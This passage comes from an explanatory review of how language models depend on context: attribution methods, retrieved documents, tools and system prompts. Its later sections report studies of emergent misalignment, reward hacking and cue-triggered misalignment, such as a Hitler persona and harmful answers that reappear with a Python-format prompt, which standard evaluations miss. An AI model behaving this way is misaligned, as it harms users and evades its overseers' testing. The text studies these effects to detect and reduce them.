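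With the original passages, the model answered 58.5% of 200 questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 28.5% after the removal and 27.0% after the replacement, and stayed at 58.5% with the duplicate. In a separate run with no passages, the model answered 22% correctly, so one well-chosen passage accounted for most of the benefit of retrieval. However, the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and when one crucial passage was missing, the model replied "Unknown". A model following that instruction should reply this way even if it remembers the answer, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from following the instruction rather than from lacking the knowledge.

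Jain and Vedam took 51 questions for which the system had retrieved at least two relevant passages, and removed two passages separately and then together. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer. Removing the first passage lowered the average score by 0.205, removing the second lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493.

These averages exaggerate the interaction. On average, removing both passages lowered the score by only 0.046 more than removing whichever passage mattered more for that question. Most of the apparent interaction arises because some questions depended on the first passage and others on the second. Redundancy was clear in seven questions (13.7%), where the model did as well with either one of the passages removed but failed with both removed. One of these asked for a book series, and its passages were about *Animorphs*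 and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model gave the same answer with either passage missing but named a different series with both missing. Jain and Vedam call such passages complementary, but since either was enough, they worked as substitutes. Seven questions are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that removing one passage at a time can miss a real dependence.

### Removing many pieces at once

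Leave-one-out scales poorly to long contexts because it needs one model run for each source plus one for the full context. Explaining a single response based on a 1,000-sentence report takes 1,001 runs if each sentence is a source. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduced this number by removing many sentences at a time. It also introduced the name *context attribution* for the general problem of finding which parts of the context led to a response.

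ContextCite keeps or deletes each sentence of the context at random, with equal probability. It then calculates the probability p that the model would give its original response with only the remaining sentences, and converts p to log(p/(1 − p)). A linear formula can fit this value more easily than p because it isn't limited to the range between 0 and 1. After repeating these steps with different random selections, ContextCite fits a formula that gives every sentence a weight and adds up the weights of the sentences present. These weights are the attribution scores.

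In one example, ContextCite used 32 random selections to estimate a weight for each of the 98 sentences in the context. Ordinary fitting cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalizes large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works when only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common in summaries and answers to questions. In the example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

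Random selections also help with redundancy, because they sometimes remove both copies of a fact. For the two overlapping documents above, a simple linear fit to the four accuracies, without the conversion or the penalty, gives each document a weight of 25, the same as its Shapley value. These weights assign credit sensibly, but the formula predicts an accuracy of 101.5% with both documents, 76.5% with one and 51.5% with neither. The predictions are poor because a sum of separate weights cannot include the term 46ab. Random selections help less when there are more copies. If ten sentences state the same fact, a random selection removes all of them only about once in a thousand tries.

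A later method, described in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), does not require new removals for each response. It removes sources from a set of training examples to learn which of the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, best predict the effect of a removal. For a new response, it estimates that effect by combining attention weights the model has already calculated. These estimates were about as accurate as those from methods that perform many removals for every example.

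AttriBoT instead speeds up leave-one-out itself, with three main shortcuts. The first reuses stored calculations for the text before the removed source, which saves about half the work. The second removes whole paragraphs first and then tests sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. The third uses a smaller model from the same family to estimate the effect on the large one. Combining such shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times as fast in some cases.

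These shortcuts can fail when measuring dependence on optional inputs. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, removing either one alone has little effect, so the second shortcut may discard both. The third assumes that the small and large models depend on the same sources. Liu and colleagues found a close match between models from the same family, but a large model later fine-tuned with an optional input may depend on it in a way the small model does not.

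None of these methods guarantees how close its estimates are, but *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee. Its method removes a piece of text by degrees, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the piece is fully present, at 1 it has no influence on other tokens, and in between its influence is reduced. The remaining text keeps its original positions, whereas deleting the piece would shift the text after it.

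The output now changes smoothly with the dials, and a Taylor series can describe it near the full context. The first-degree terms describe each dial's immediate effect, and the higher-degree terms describe curvature and interactions. The guarantee requires *stability*, which means that these terms shrink quickly. Let T_r stand for all the coefficients of degree r, and measure their size by the square root of the sum of their squares. For every positive number B and every degree r, the size must satisfy:

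size of T_r ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

Here α(B) is a bound that should not grow with context length. With B = 4, the limit falls by a factor of four with each degree, so the algorithm can drop all but the first few degrees.

To estimate those few degrees, the algorithm moves all the dials at once in a random direction. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, then provides information about every piece of text in a single run. This is why the number of runs need not grow with the length of the context. After combining many such "sketches", the algorithm removes the pieces with the most uncertain estimates one by one and measures their effects exactly. For n pieces of text and an error proportional to ε, the number of evaluation calls is at most of the order of:

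min(n, √log(1/ε) / ε)

Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method limited to the same kind of calls can do better by more than a constant factor. However, the constants in their proof are large. For an error of α(4)/16 with 99% confidence, they give about 19,500 calls, so if the list has fewer pieces than that, the algorithm removes each one in turn. Strong interactions weaken the guarantee further. If the two overlapping documents were part of a very long context and accuracy followed the formula given earlier, α(4) would have to be at least 520 points. The guaranteed error would then be about 32 points, when the leave-one-out scores being estimated are only 2 points.

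The experiment was much smaller than the theory allows for. Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, received 12 short news items and a question about a heat-sensitive coating, which only the seventh item answered. The researchers measured the exact effect of removing that item and used eight sketches per trial to estimate the effects of removing the others. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four degrees, as stability requires, and the new sketches varied less than those of an earlier method. But the stability test always kept the one important item in the context, so it covered only items that were irrelevant to the question. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that removing all 12 items one by one might have been faster.

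### Removing single words

Leave-one-out tests can remove single tokens, though the results are sometimes hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from CLADDER, a program that generates such questions from templates. They asked each question 100 times in its original form and 100 times with each token removed. The model always answered one question correctly in its original form, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy to about 0%. On a nearly identical question, its original accuracy was only 8%, and removing any one of several unimportant-looking tokens raised it to nearly 100%.

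An accuracy near zero on yes-or-no questions means that the model reliably switched to the opposite answer. If it had only lost the information it needed, it would have been right about half the time. The strangeness objection doesn't explain the collapse well either, since a missing half of a compound word is a minor slip of a kind that is common in ordinary text.

Removing essential information had much less effect. Taking out the description of which variables influence which, the background conditions, or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without some or all of the probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably rely on superficial patterns learned from published CLADDER questions. Simple statistical models can also use these patterns,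 which supports that explanation. Models may be less sensitive to single words when they reason first, since reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on this type of question from 74.9% to 99.1%.

If deleting half a word can reverse an answer, then a changed answer after deleting a document is weak evidence that the model used the document's content. Researchers can estimate a baseline by deleting irrelevant passages of the same length from the same prompt and measuring how often the answer changes. The evidence is stronger if deleting the document changes the answer clearly more often than that.

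## Retrieved documents and tools

A model that receives a retrieved document may already recall an answer, and the document can agree or disagree with it. The document's effect therefore depends on both its content and what the model recalls.

A language model processes a retrieved document and draws on what it learned in training in the same computation, with no separate step for comparing them. Each layer of the network updates a shared internal state using earlier tokens, including the document, and the model's weights. The final state sets the probability of each possible next token. If the model is asked for Australia's capital, "Canberra" becomes more likely when the document and the weights both support it. If they support different cities, the answer depends on which contributes more to the final state.

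Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared these internal states for prompts with relevant, misleading and unrelated documents. In Llama 4, the states for unrelated documents were separate from the others by layer 23, while those for relevant and misleading documents stayed mixed until about layer 35. In later layers, the states with a relevant document moved close to the states with no document. Yeh and Li conclude that late layers favour parametric knowledge, but they rely largely on two-dimensional plots, and the models' answers are evidence against this. Given a relevant document, Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 65.2% of the trivia questions it had got wrong unaided, so a small movement in such a plot can apparently accompany a completely different answer.

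Whether a model should follow a retrieved document depends on how confident the model is in its own answer and how reliable the source is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model that is 80% confident in A (odds of 4 to 1) receives a document supporting B. If documents from this source are right 90% of the time, the odds for A fall to 4 × 1/9, a probability of 31%, and the model should switch to B. If they are right only 70% of the time, the odds fall to 4 × 3/7, a probability of 63%, and the model should keep A. In practice, a model rarely has good estimates of its own accuracy or the source's.

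### Four cases

If "right unaided" means that the model answers correctly with no document, there are four possible combinations:

| | Document right | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right unaided | The document confirms the answer, though the extra text may still distract the model | The model should keep its answer |
| Model wrong unaided | The model should change its answer | Neither source has the answer, so the model should decline |

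Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, measured how often models fail in the two cases where the model and the document disagree. They paired yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss, with web documents. Each of the 920 test items has one document that agrees with the scientific evidence and one that contradicts it. They defined two conditional rates:

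failure to correct = (wrong unaided and still wrong with the correct document) / (wrong unaided)

abandonment = (right unaided but wrong with the incorrect document) / (right unaided)

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to correct 66.5% of its wrong answers and abandoned 58.7% of its right ones. For Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with further medical training, the rates were 38.3% and 31.9%. (The paper's separate counts of changed answers imply abandonment rates of about 52% and 29%, which still leaves a wide gap between the models.)

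The prompt told the models to answer from the document and allowed only "yes" or "no", so abandonment here partly reflects these instructions, not just poor judgement. The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a right answer is also weak evidence of knowledge.

The two rates can move in opposite directions, since a model that followed every document would correct all its errors and abandon all its right answers. Medical training lowered both rates for the Llama model, but it seems to have made a Qwen model more likely to follow documents whether or not they were correct. The Qwen model's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 87.6% with a correct document and fell from 54.7% to 41.5% with an incorrect one. When a model receives both documents, their order can also matter. GPT-4o scored 94.5% with the correct document first and 81.1% with it second.

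Neither rate covers the case in which the model and the document are both right, which ought to be the easiest. Yet the Llama model's accuracy fell from 77.9% with no document to 70.0% with a correct one. The change in accuracy has two parts:

change = (share wrong unaided × share of those corrected) − (share right unaided × share of those lost)

Giving this model the correct documents changed 7.4% of all answers from wrong to right and 15.3% from right to wrong, a net loss of 7.9 points. The model got about a fifth of its previously right answers wrong, even though the documents supported those right answers.

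### When a document's presence does harm

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found the same problem in a wider range of small models. Pandey took 1,000 questions from two standard collections and sorted them by whether each model answered them correctly unaided. The models then answered again with passages from a search system, and again with "oracle" passages, the top one of which always contained the answer. The oracle results cover the 756 questions for which such a passage existed.

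| Model size (parameters) | Right unaided | Accuracy on those questions: search / oracle | Accuracy on the others: search / oracle | Net change with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 36.0% / 43.0% | 4.6% / 10.0% | −1.6 points |
| 3 billion | 13.6% | 46.4% / 54.4% | 6.2% / 12.8% | −1.9 points |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 48.8% / 58.4% | 8.0% / 14.6% | −3.0 points |

On the questions it had answered correctly unaided, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 51.2 points with search results and 41.6 with oracle passages. On the rest, search results gained it 8.0 points. Weighting each change by its share of the questions gives the net effect:

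(0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2) = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points

With oracle passages, the same calculation gives a net gain of 4.2 points (11.9 − 7.7), so the net loss is partly due to poor search. The system searched only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and its top five passages included the answer for 16.3% of the questions.

The separate figures look more dramatic than the net effect partly because Pandey sorted the questions by whether the model had already answered them correctly. The model starts at 100% on one group and zero on the other, so changing the prompt can only lower the first score and can only raise the second. The net figure avoids this problem because it covers both groups. Strict scoring also contributes to the losses, because it counted a correct answer inside a longer sentence as wrong.

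Pandey attributes the harm in models below 7 billion parameters to the presence of context rather than its quality, because oracle passages, which contain the answer, did not do significantly less harm than search results. But the samples were small (fewer than 100 questions for the 1.5-billion-parameter model), and both models scored 7 to 8 points higher with the oracle passages. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was significant. The presence of text clearly causes much of the harm, since even an oracle passage lowered this model's score by 41.6 points. Without a test using meaningless filler of the same length, it is hard to separate the effect of the added length from that of the passages' content.

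Telling the model that it could rely on its own knowledge hardly helped. In a smaller test, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.0% when told to use the passages, 12.5% when told it could ignore them, and 19.5% when given no passages.

This is distraction, which is close to the opposite of dependence, because these models did badly when the document was present rather than when it was missing. On the questions that the 7-billion-parameter model could answer unaided, the removal loss is 48.8 − 100 = −51.2 points, so removing the documents would help. These results don't measure baseline shortfall, because Pandey did not train any models with retrieval. The remedy for distraction is fewer or better documents, while the remedy for dependence is practice without them.

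In larger models, much of the apparent distraction from unrelated documents is a refusal to answer. Yeh and Li gave Gemma 3 27B unrelated documents along with trivia questions that it could answer unaided. The base model, which had only general training, answered 89.4% correctly. The instruction-tuned version, which had further training to follow requests, answered 1.7% correctly and declined to answer 97.6%. The knowledge was probably still there, but a prompt that supplies a document can imply that the answer should come from it. When a relevant document was present, adding three unrelated ones lowered the instruction-tuned model's accuracy only slightly, from 90.4% to 87.7%.

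### Does training with documents weaken recall?

It plausibly would, because a document that already gives the answer leaves training less to correct, like the medical prefix described earlier. When a language model learns to predict a token, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 5% with no document and 95% with a document that states it. The signal is then 19 times weaker with the document (0.05 rather than 0.95). If the document were always present, training would push the model much less to store the fact in its weights.

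Measuring this baseline shortfall requires training two models on the same questions and answers, one with retrieved documents and one without, then testing both closed-book, with no documents or tools. *Knowing When to Ask*, discussed earlier, made a similar comparison and found practically no shortfall, but it trained models to recognize when to call a tool. The weaker signal should matter most when models are taught new facts with the answers already in view, which its training did not do.

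Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied a related choice: how much text to use for training and how much to keep in a searchable store. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, then tested them with stores of different sizes. They fitted the following formula to the loss on the correct answer:

loss with retrieval = loss without it − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

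N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store, while C, δ, ζ and η are fitted constants. A positive δ means that smaller models gain more from retrieval, and a positive ζ means that models with less training per parameter gain more. Both were positive on seven of nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, δ was 0.604 and ζ was 0.258. A model a tenth of the size, with the same training per parameter, would gain about four times as much (10^0.604). A model of the same size, with a tenth of the training per parameter, would gain about 1.8 times as much (10^0.258).

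This seems to support the idea that documents simply make up for what a model has not memorized. However, on multiple-choice tests, retrieval improved accuracy more for larger and better-trained models. In a weak model, a document can raise the probability of the right answer without making it the most likely choice.

Retrieval also helped with text the models had already seen. For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving from their own training text gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving from new text. Models evidently have trouble recalling much of what they were trained on, so a large benefit from retrieval doesn't mean the information was new to the model.

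Singh and colleagues introduced retrieval only after training, so they measured what documents add to models that learned without them. Their results cannot show whether training with documents would have weakened recall. The results are still relevant to deciding which facts to leave out of training, because a fact kept only in the document store becomes unavailable when the store fails.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took this design to an extreme. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A placeholder stays the same within a document but not across documents, so the model can learn how sentences work without learning facts about particular people. They compared each "KnowledgeLess" model with a standard one of the same design, trained on the same amount of text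 with the names left in. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training:

| Test | Model | Accuracy with supporting text | Accuracy without it | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts) | Standard | 36.6% | 27.3% | 9.3 points |
| LAMA (simple facts) | KnowledgeLess | 42.4% | 2.1% | 40.3 points |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages) | Standard | 47.7% | 24.7% | 23.0 points |
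| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages) | KnowledgeLess | 53.8% | 1.1% | 52.7 points |

The KnowledgeLess models were better at using supporting text but recalled almost nothing without it. On LAMA, their advantage with supporting text was 5.8 points, and their deficit without it was 25.2 points. That deficit is expected because the design withholds facts, so it isn't evidence that practice with documents causes forgetting. The system also masks names in the test questions, so a model asked for the birthplace of PERSON1 can't recall the answer even if its weights contain it. Masking may even make reading easier, because the answer is often one of a few placeholders in the text. Cohen and colleagues report that the main trends held when they varied the masking at test time.

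### Whether reliance on documents is desirable

One reason for a model to rely on retrieved documents is that people can replace an outdated document quickly, while changing a fact in the model's weights requires more training and may disturb other facts. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and their cited sources. On questions whose sources dated from 2025, GPT-5 scored 30.4% with no documents and 83.5% with retrieval. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 10.1% to 73.6%, so retrieval also cut the gap between a strong model and a much weaker one from 20.3 to 9.9 percentage points.

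The other main advantage is grounding, which lets a reader check an answer against the document it came from, as they can't with an answer from a model's memory. A model with less knowledge stored in its parameters may also be more likely to look things up. When Cohen and colleagues gave their models an optional search tool, the KnowledgeLess model used it on 56% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 41% for the standard model. Its rate of answers unsupported by the evidence was 13.2%, compared with 21.5% for the standard model.

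One argument against relying on retrieval is that a search can fail or return something false, and the model then needs parametric knowledge as a backup and a check. In Do and colleagues' tests, when the search had missed at least some of the necessary documents, GPT-5 still answered 55.4% of questions correctly and 18.1% incorrectly. Some of the correct answers may have come from the documents it did find. A model with no knowledge of medicine has little basis for rejecting a false health page. Answering from each document separately and then combining the answers can limit the influence of a single bad document, but it doesn't help if most of them are wrong.

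The strength of each case depends on whether the system can safely decline to answer. An assistant that answers questions about a company's current refund policy should rely on the policy document and decline to answer without it, since a remembered policy may be out of date. A medical assistant for clinics with unreliable connections needs to keep working offline, so the two should have different targets for removal loss. Baseline shortfall is easier to judge. If two systems perform equally well with documents, the one that can also work without them is preferable, as long as it declines to answer when its memory is likely to be out of date.

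### Tools and written procedures

Agents can also come to rely on tools without any change to their weights. In *EvoTER*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a robot agent around a language model with fixed weights and a library of written skills. Each skill describes which tools to call, how to calculate their settings, how to check the result and what to do if something goes wrong. After a series of attempts, the language model diagnoses the failures and proposes changes to the library. The system keeps the changes only if they raise the success rate in new trials. After three rounds, success on 50 simulated household tasks rose from 53.6% to 80.4%.

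The researchers then froze the library and removed one group of tools at a time, testing the agent on ten tasks with five trials each. The complete system succeeded in 92% of trials. Success fell to 50% without the perception tools, which locate objects in images, and to 40% without the planning tools, which work out how to move the arm without collisions. It fell to 28% without the vision-language-action policy, a separate network that converts images and instructions directly into movements. The agent could make a new plan with the remaining tools, but this did not make up for the loss.

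Results varied widely between the tasks behind these averages. When sorting bottles for recycling, the agent never succeeded without planning but succeeded in 80% of trials without the vision-language-action policy. When stirring vegetables, it succeeded in 20% of trials without planning and in none without the policy. These figures are rough because each task had only five trials, so a single success changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

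The removal losses of 42, 52 and 64 points don't establish a baseline shortfall. That would require a comparison with a second library developed without the missing tools. Some shortfall seems likely, because every change to the library was tested with all the tools available, and skills weren't rewarded for working when a tool was missing.

A written library is at least easier to revise than a network's weights. When Zhou and colleagues moved the library from simulation to a real robot, the robot succeeded in one of five trials on each of three long tasks. After further revision of the library on the robot, it succeeded in four, five and five. These results show that the procedures could be adapted when the physical conditions and some of the tools changed, but they did not test recovery from a missing tool.

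### Searching for the wrong reason

An agent's decision to use a tool can depend on an irrelevant input. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which the model could run Python code. In one version, every factual question began with a made-up source label that looked like an entry in a web index but carried no information about the answer.

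The researchers then put the label in front of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agent made 40.1 searches per 100 problems with the label and 0.9 without it, an increase of 39.2. On harder problems, the increase was 19.9 searches per 100 problems. Accuracy on GSM8K was similar, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so an evaluation that checked only final answers would not have detected the extra searches.

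Python use did not rise in the same way. When the mathematics problems carried labels that suggested code during training, adding those labels to factual questions from the same source as the training set raised Python use by at most about 5 points, roughly the same as in an agent trained without labels. Yang and colleagues argue that the agent had learned to use search well but had made little progress on the mathematics problems, so it had no successful Python habit for the label to trigger. The label's meaning also mattered. When code-like labels accompanied the factual questions in training, they increased searches on mathematics problems by no more than 3.5 points. These comparisons come from one model trained once per condition, so the explanation remains tentative.

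Making the cue less reliable in training largely prevented the habit. With a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, searches on the harder problems rose by 21.7 points when all the training examples with the cue were factual questions. The rise was 11.7 points when 80% of those examples were factual questions, zero when 70% were, and 2.1 points when 50% were, close to the 1.5 points in an agent trained without the cue.

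Yang and colleagues also tried directly correcting the agent's decisions to call tools. A second language model classified each tool call as necessary or unnecessary, and the agent lost half a point of reward for each unnecessary one. After this training, the cues had almost no effect on searches, and accuracy on the mathematics problems was as good as before or better. But search is almost never useful on those problems, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would pass the same test. Checking for that requires testing the agent, with and without the cues, on factual questions it cannot answer from memory.

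## System prompts and other fixed text

Yang and colleagues' agent learned to search the web when it saw a certain label. A model can learn to treat a system prompt as a cue in the same way, and it has more opportunity to do so because developers often put the same prompt before every example in a fine-tuning set.

*Augur* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose one of five permitted actions in response to a product or policy change. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in 8 of 11 test cases with the finished product's prompt, but in none with a generic prompt, because it recommended actions outside the list, such as a "rollback". The original Qwen3-32B also recommended actions outside the list under the generic prompt, but fine-tuning widened the gap in scores between the two prompts.

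The zero reflects a failure of format, so it is weak evidence about the model's judgement. A model can fail this way without being fine-tuned on a particular prompt. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), the chat model Phi-3.5-mini almost always broke the required answer format when it had no system prompt and no worked examples, but almost never did when it had a system prompt.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call a behaviour *conditionalized* to a pattern if the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour much more strongly with the pattern than with a varied set of prompts that lack it. The pattern may be an instruction, an irrelevant sentence, or just the special markers that surround a system prompt. The medical textbook experiment described earlier shows how this can happen.

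### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method that relies on this effect, for data that teach a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. The developer fine-tunes the model with a system prompt that requests the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt after training. Most of the unwanted trait should disappear with it.

In their simplest example, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers rewritten in capitalised Spanish. The model then used capitalised Spanish even in reply to unrelated chat requests. They repeated the training with a system prompt, which they removed for testing. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish.", the model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When it was "You always capitalize your responses", the model learned to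 reply in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

If the training examples name capitals in Spanish, a model instructed to speak Spanish is already likely to answer in Spanish, so training mainly has to teach the capitals. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the instruction's effect as leave-one-out attribution does, by subtracting the response's log-probability without the instruction from its log-probability with it. The more the instruction raises the log-probability of flawed examples, the less the flaw contributes to what training still has to teach. Some instructions have little effect. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts that requested harmful advice often failed to elicit it from the original model, perhaps because the model refused.

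To test the explanation, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the results only partly support the explanation.

A more serious use of the method is to limit *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as code with hidden security flaws, often starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. It may praise Nazis or recommend dangerous medical treatments, for example. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on such code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without the prompt, the model still wrote insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. Training with a prompt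 that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

Inoculation is meant to produce a large baseline shortfall in the unwanted trait and none in the wanted one. Tan and colleagues did not fully achieve this even in the simple example. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its use of capital letters, though the same training did not have this effect in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

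### Fixed prompts that suppress wanted traits

Riché and Warncke, who had both worked on the original paper, went on to examine this side effect in seven experimental setups. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with training under a fixed inoculation prompt, under thousands of rephrasings of that prompt, and under irrelevant sentences such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." The ratings in this table are their own:

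| Traits in the training data (wanted / unwanted) | Do irrelevant prompts suppress a trait? | Does a fixed inoculation prompt suppress both? | Does rephrasing restore the wanted trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs such as French / playful | Strong effect | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Spanish / capitals, in either role | No, the opposite | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Bad medical advice / general misalignment | Moderate effect | Strong effect | Strong effect |
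| Insecure code / general misalignment | Moderate effect | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Reward hacking / general misalignment | Moderate effect | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Persuasion / toxicity | Moderate effect | Moderate effect | Inconclusive |
| Code that exploits known tests / general misalignment | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

(Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In the rows with general misalignment, the "wanted" trait is a stand-in for whatever narrow skill a developer might want to teach.)

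In the setup with playful French answers, a fixed instruction to be playful suppressed the French as well as the playfulness. Using thousands of different wordings of the instruction brought back most of the French and only a little of the unwanted playfulness. In most of the other setups, though, rephrasing also brought back much of the unwanted trait, and in the reward-hacking setup it removed most of the protection against misalignment.

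Irrelevant prompts sometimes suppressed traits as effectively as inoculation prompts, but nobody could predict which traits they would affect. Switching from one bland prompt to another between training and testing could be enough to suppress a trait. For example, models trained on insecure code with Qwen's standard system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant" gave fewer misaligned answers than those trained and tested with the helpful-assistant prompt.

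The Spanish and capitals setup was an exception, which shows that training with fixed text does not always make a behaviour depend on that text. Irrelevant prompts did not suppress either trait, and both traits carried over to unrelated chat requests better than after ordinary training, which surprised the researchers. On mathematics problems like those in the training set, the models showed both traits almost all the time, whichever of these prompts they had been trained with.

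The evidence has other limits. The models were fairly weak, and each data point came from a single training run. In several setups the unwanted trait grows out of the wanted one, so anything that weakens learning of the wanted trait, such as writing insecure code, may also reduce the unwanted one, such as misalignment. Some of the inoculation prompts described the training task so completely that the model had almost nothing left to learn, which would suppress every trait. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the trait it targets. They also conclude that conditionalization accounts for part of the published effects, but they could not determine how much.

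To separate the effect of inoculation from that of an unfamiliar test context, Riché and Warncke recommend training another model with an irrelevant prompt and testing all the models with a prompt that none of them saw in training. Another check is to vary the wording of the inoculation prompt. If the wanted trait returns, the fixed wording was probably suppressing it, though varied wording may also weaken the inoculation. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes stratified inoculation, which varies the prompts on the clean examples instead.

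### Misalignment that reappears with a cue

If a prompt only hides a behaviour, a similar prompt may bring it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* for several supposed remedies for emergent misalignment, including the common method of diluting harmful data with harmless data.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, with three training runs for most mixtures. They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. The researchers then added a system prompt that required answers to be formatted as a Python string, which resembles the format of the code in training. With this prompt, 22.3% of answers were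 misaligned for the mixture with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% for the mixture with 90%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

The cue can also be a topic. After GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, it gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead.

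Models trained with inoculation prompts had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting instruction as those 90 examples. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", models from most runs almost never did so without a system prompt. But when the training prompt was used again, the rate was close to 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought back the persona. Results varied widely between runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. After training with a different inoculation prompt, only close variants of that prompt brought back the persona.

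GPT-4.1, trained under an instruction to answer trivia questions wrongly, gave fewer misaligned answers to other questions when it had written its own training answers. With the instruction present, the rate was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that did not reason. It fell to 6.3% after training on answers from a model that did reason, with the reasoning deleted, and to 3.1% when the reasoning was kept. The reasoning text itself therefore seems to account for only a small part of the improvement.

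Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies useful because they often eliminate misalignment in ordinary contexts and reduce it when a cue is present. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt. But a developer may wrongly take a clean result on the standard questions as proof that the misalignment is gone. Those questions usually come without the cue, and testing with the prompt removed misses misalignment that appears only when the cue is present. A better test adds features of the training data to the questions, which requires knowing what the harmful examples looked like.

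### Predicting which prompts matter

No one can test every prompt, so it would help to know which ones are likely to revive a behaviour. Similarity to the wording of the training prompt is a poor predictor. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model inoculated with the malicious-assistant prompt.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice, always with the malicious-assistant prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 48.1% of the time with that prompt and 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt. For many other prompts, they recorded the model's internal state just before its answer and measured how close it was to the average state in training. In the smaller model, this closeness had a rank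 correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning between the prompts.

The difference was larger for a model inoculated against capital letters, with correlations of 0.90 and −0.24. Similarity of meaning probably failed as a predictor here because a prompt that forbids capitals is close in meaning to one that demands them. These correlations don't show that the internal state causes the behaviour to return, but a developer with the model's weights and the training prompt could use the method to choose which rewordings to test first.

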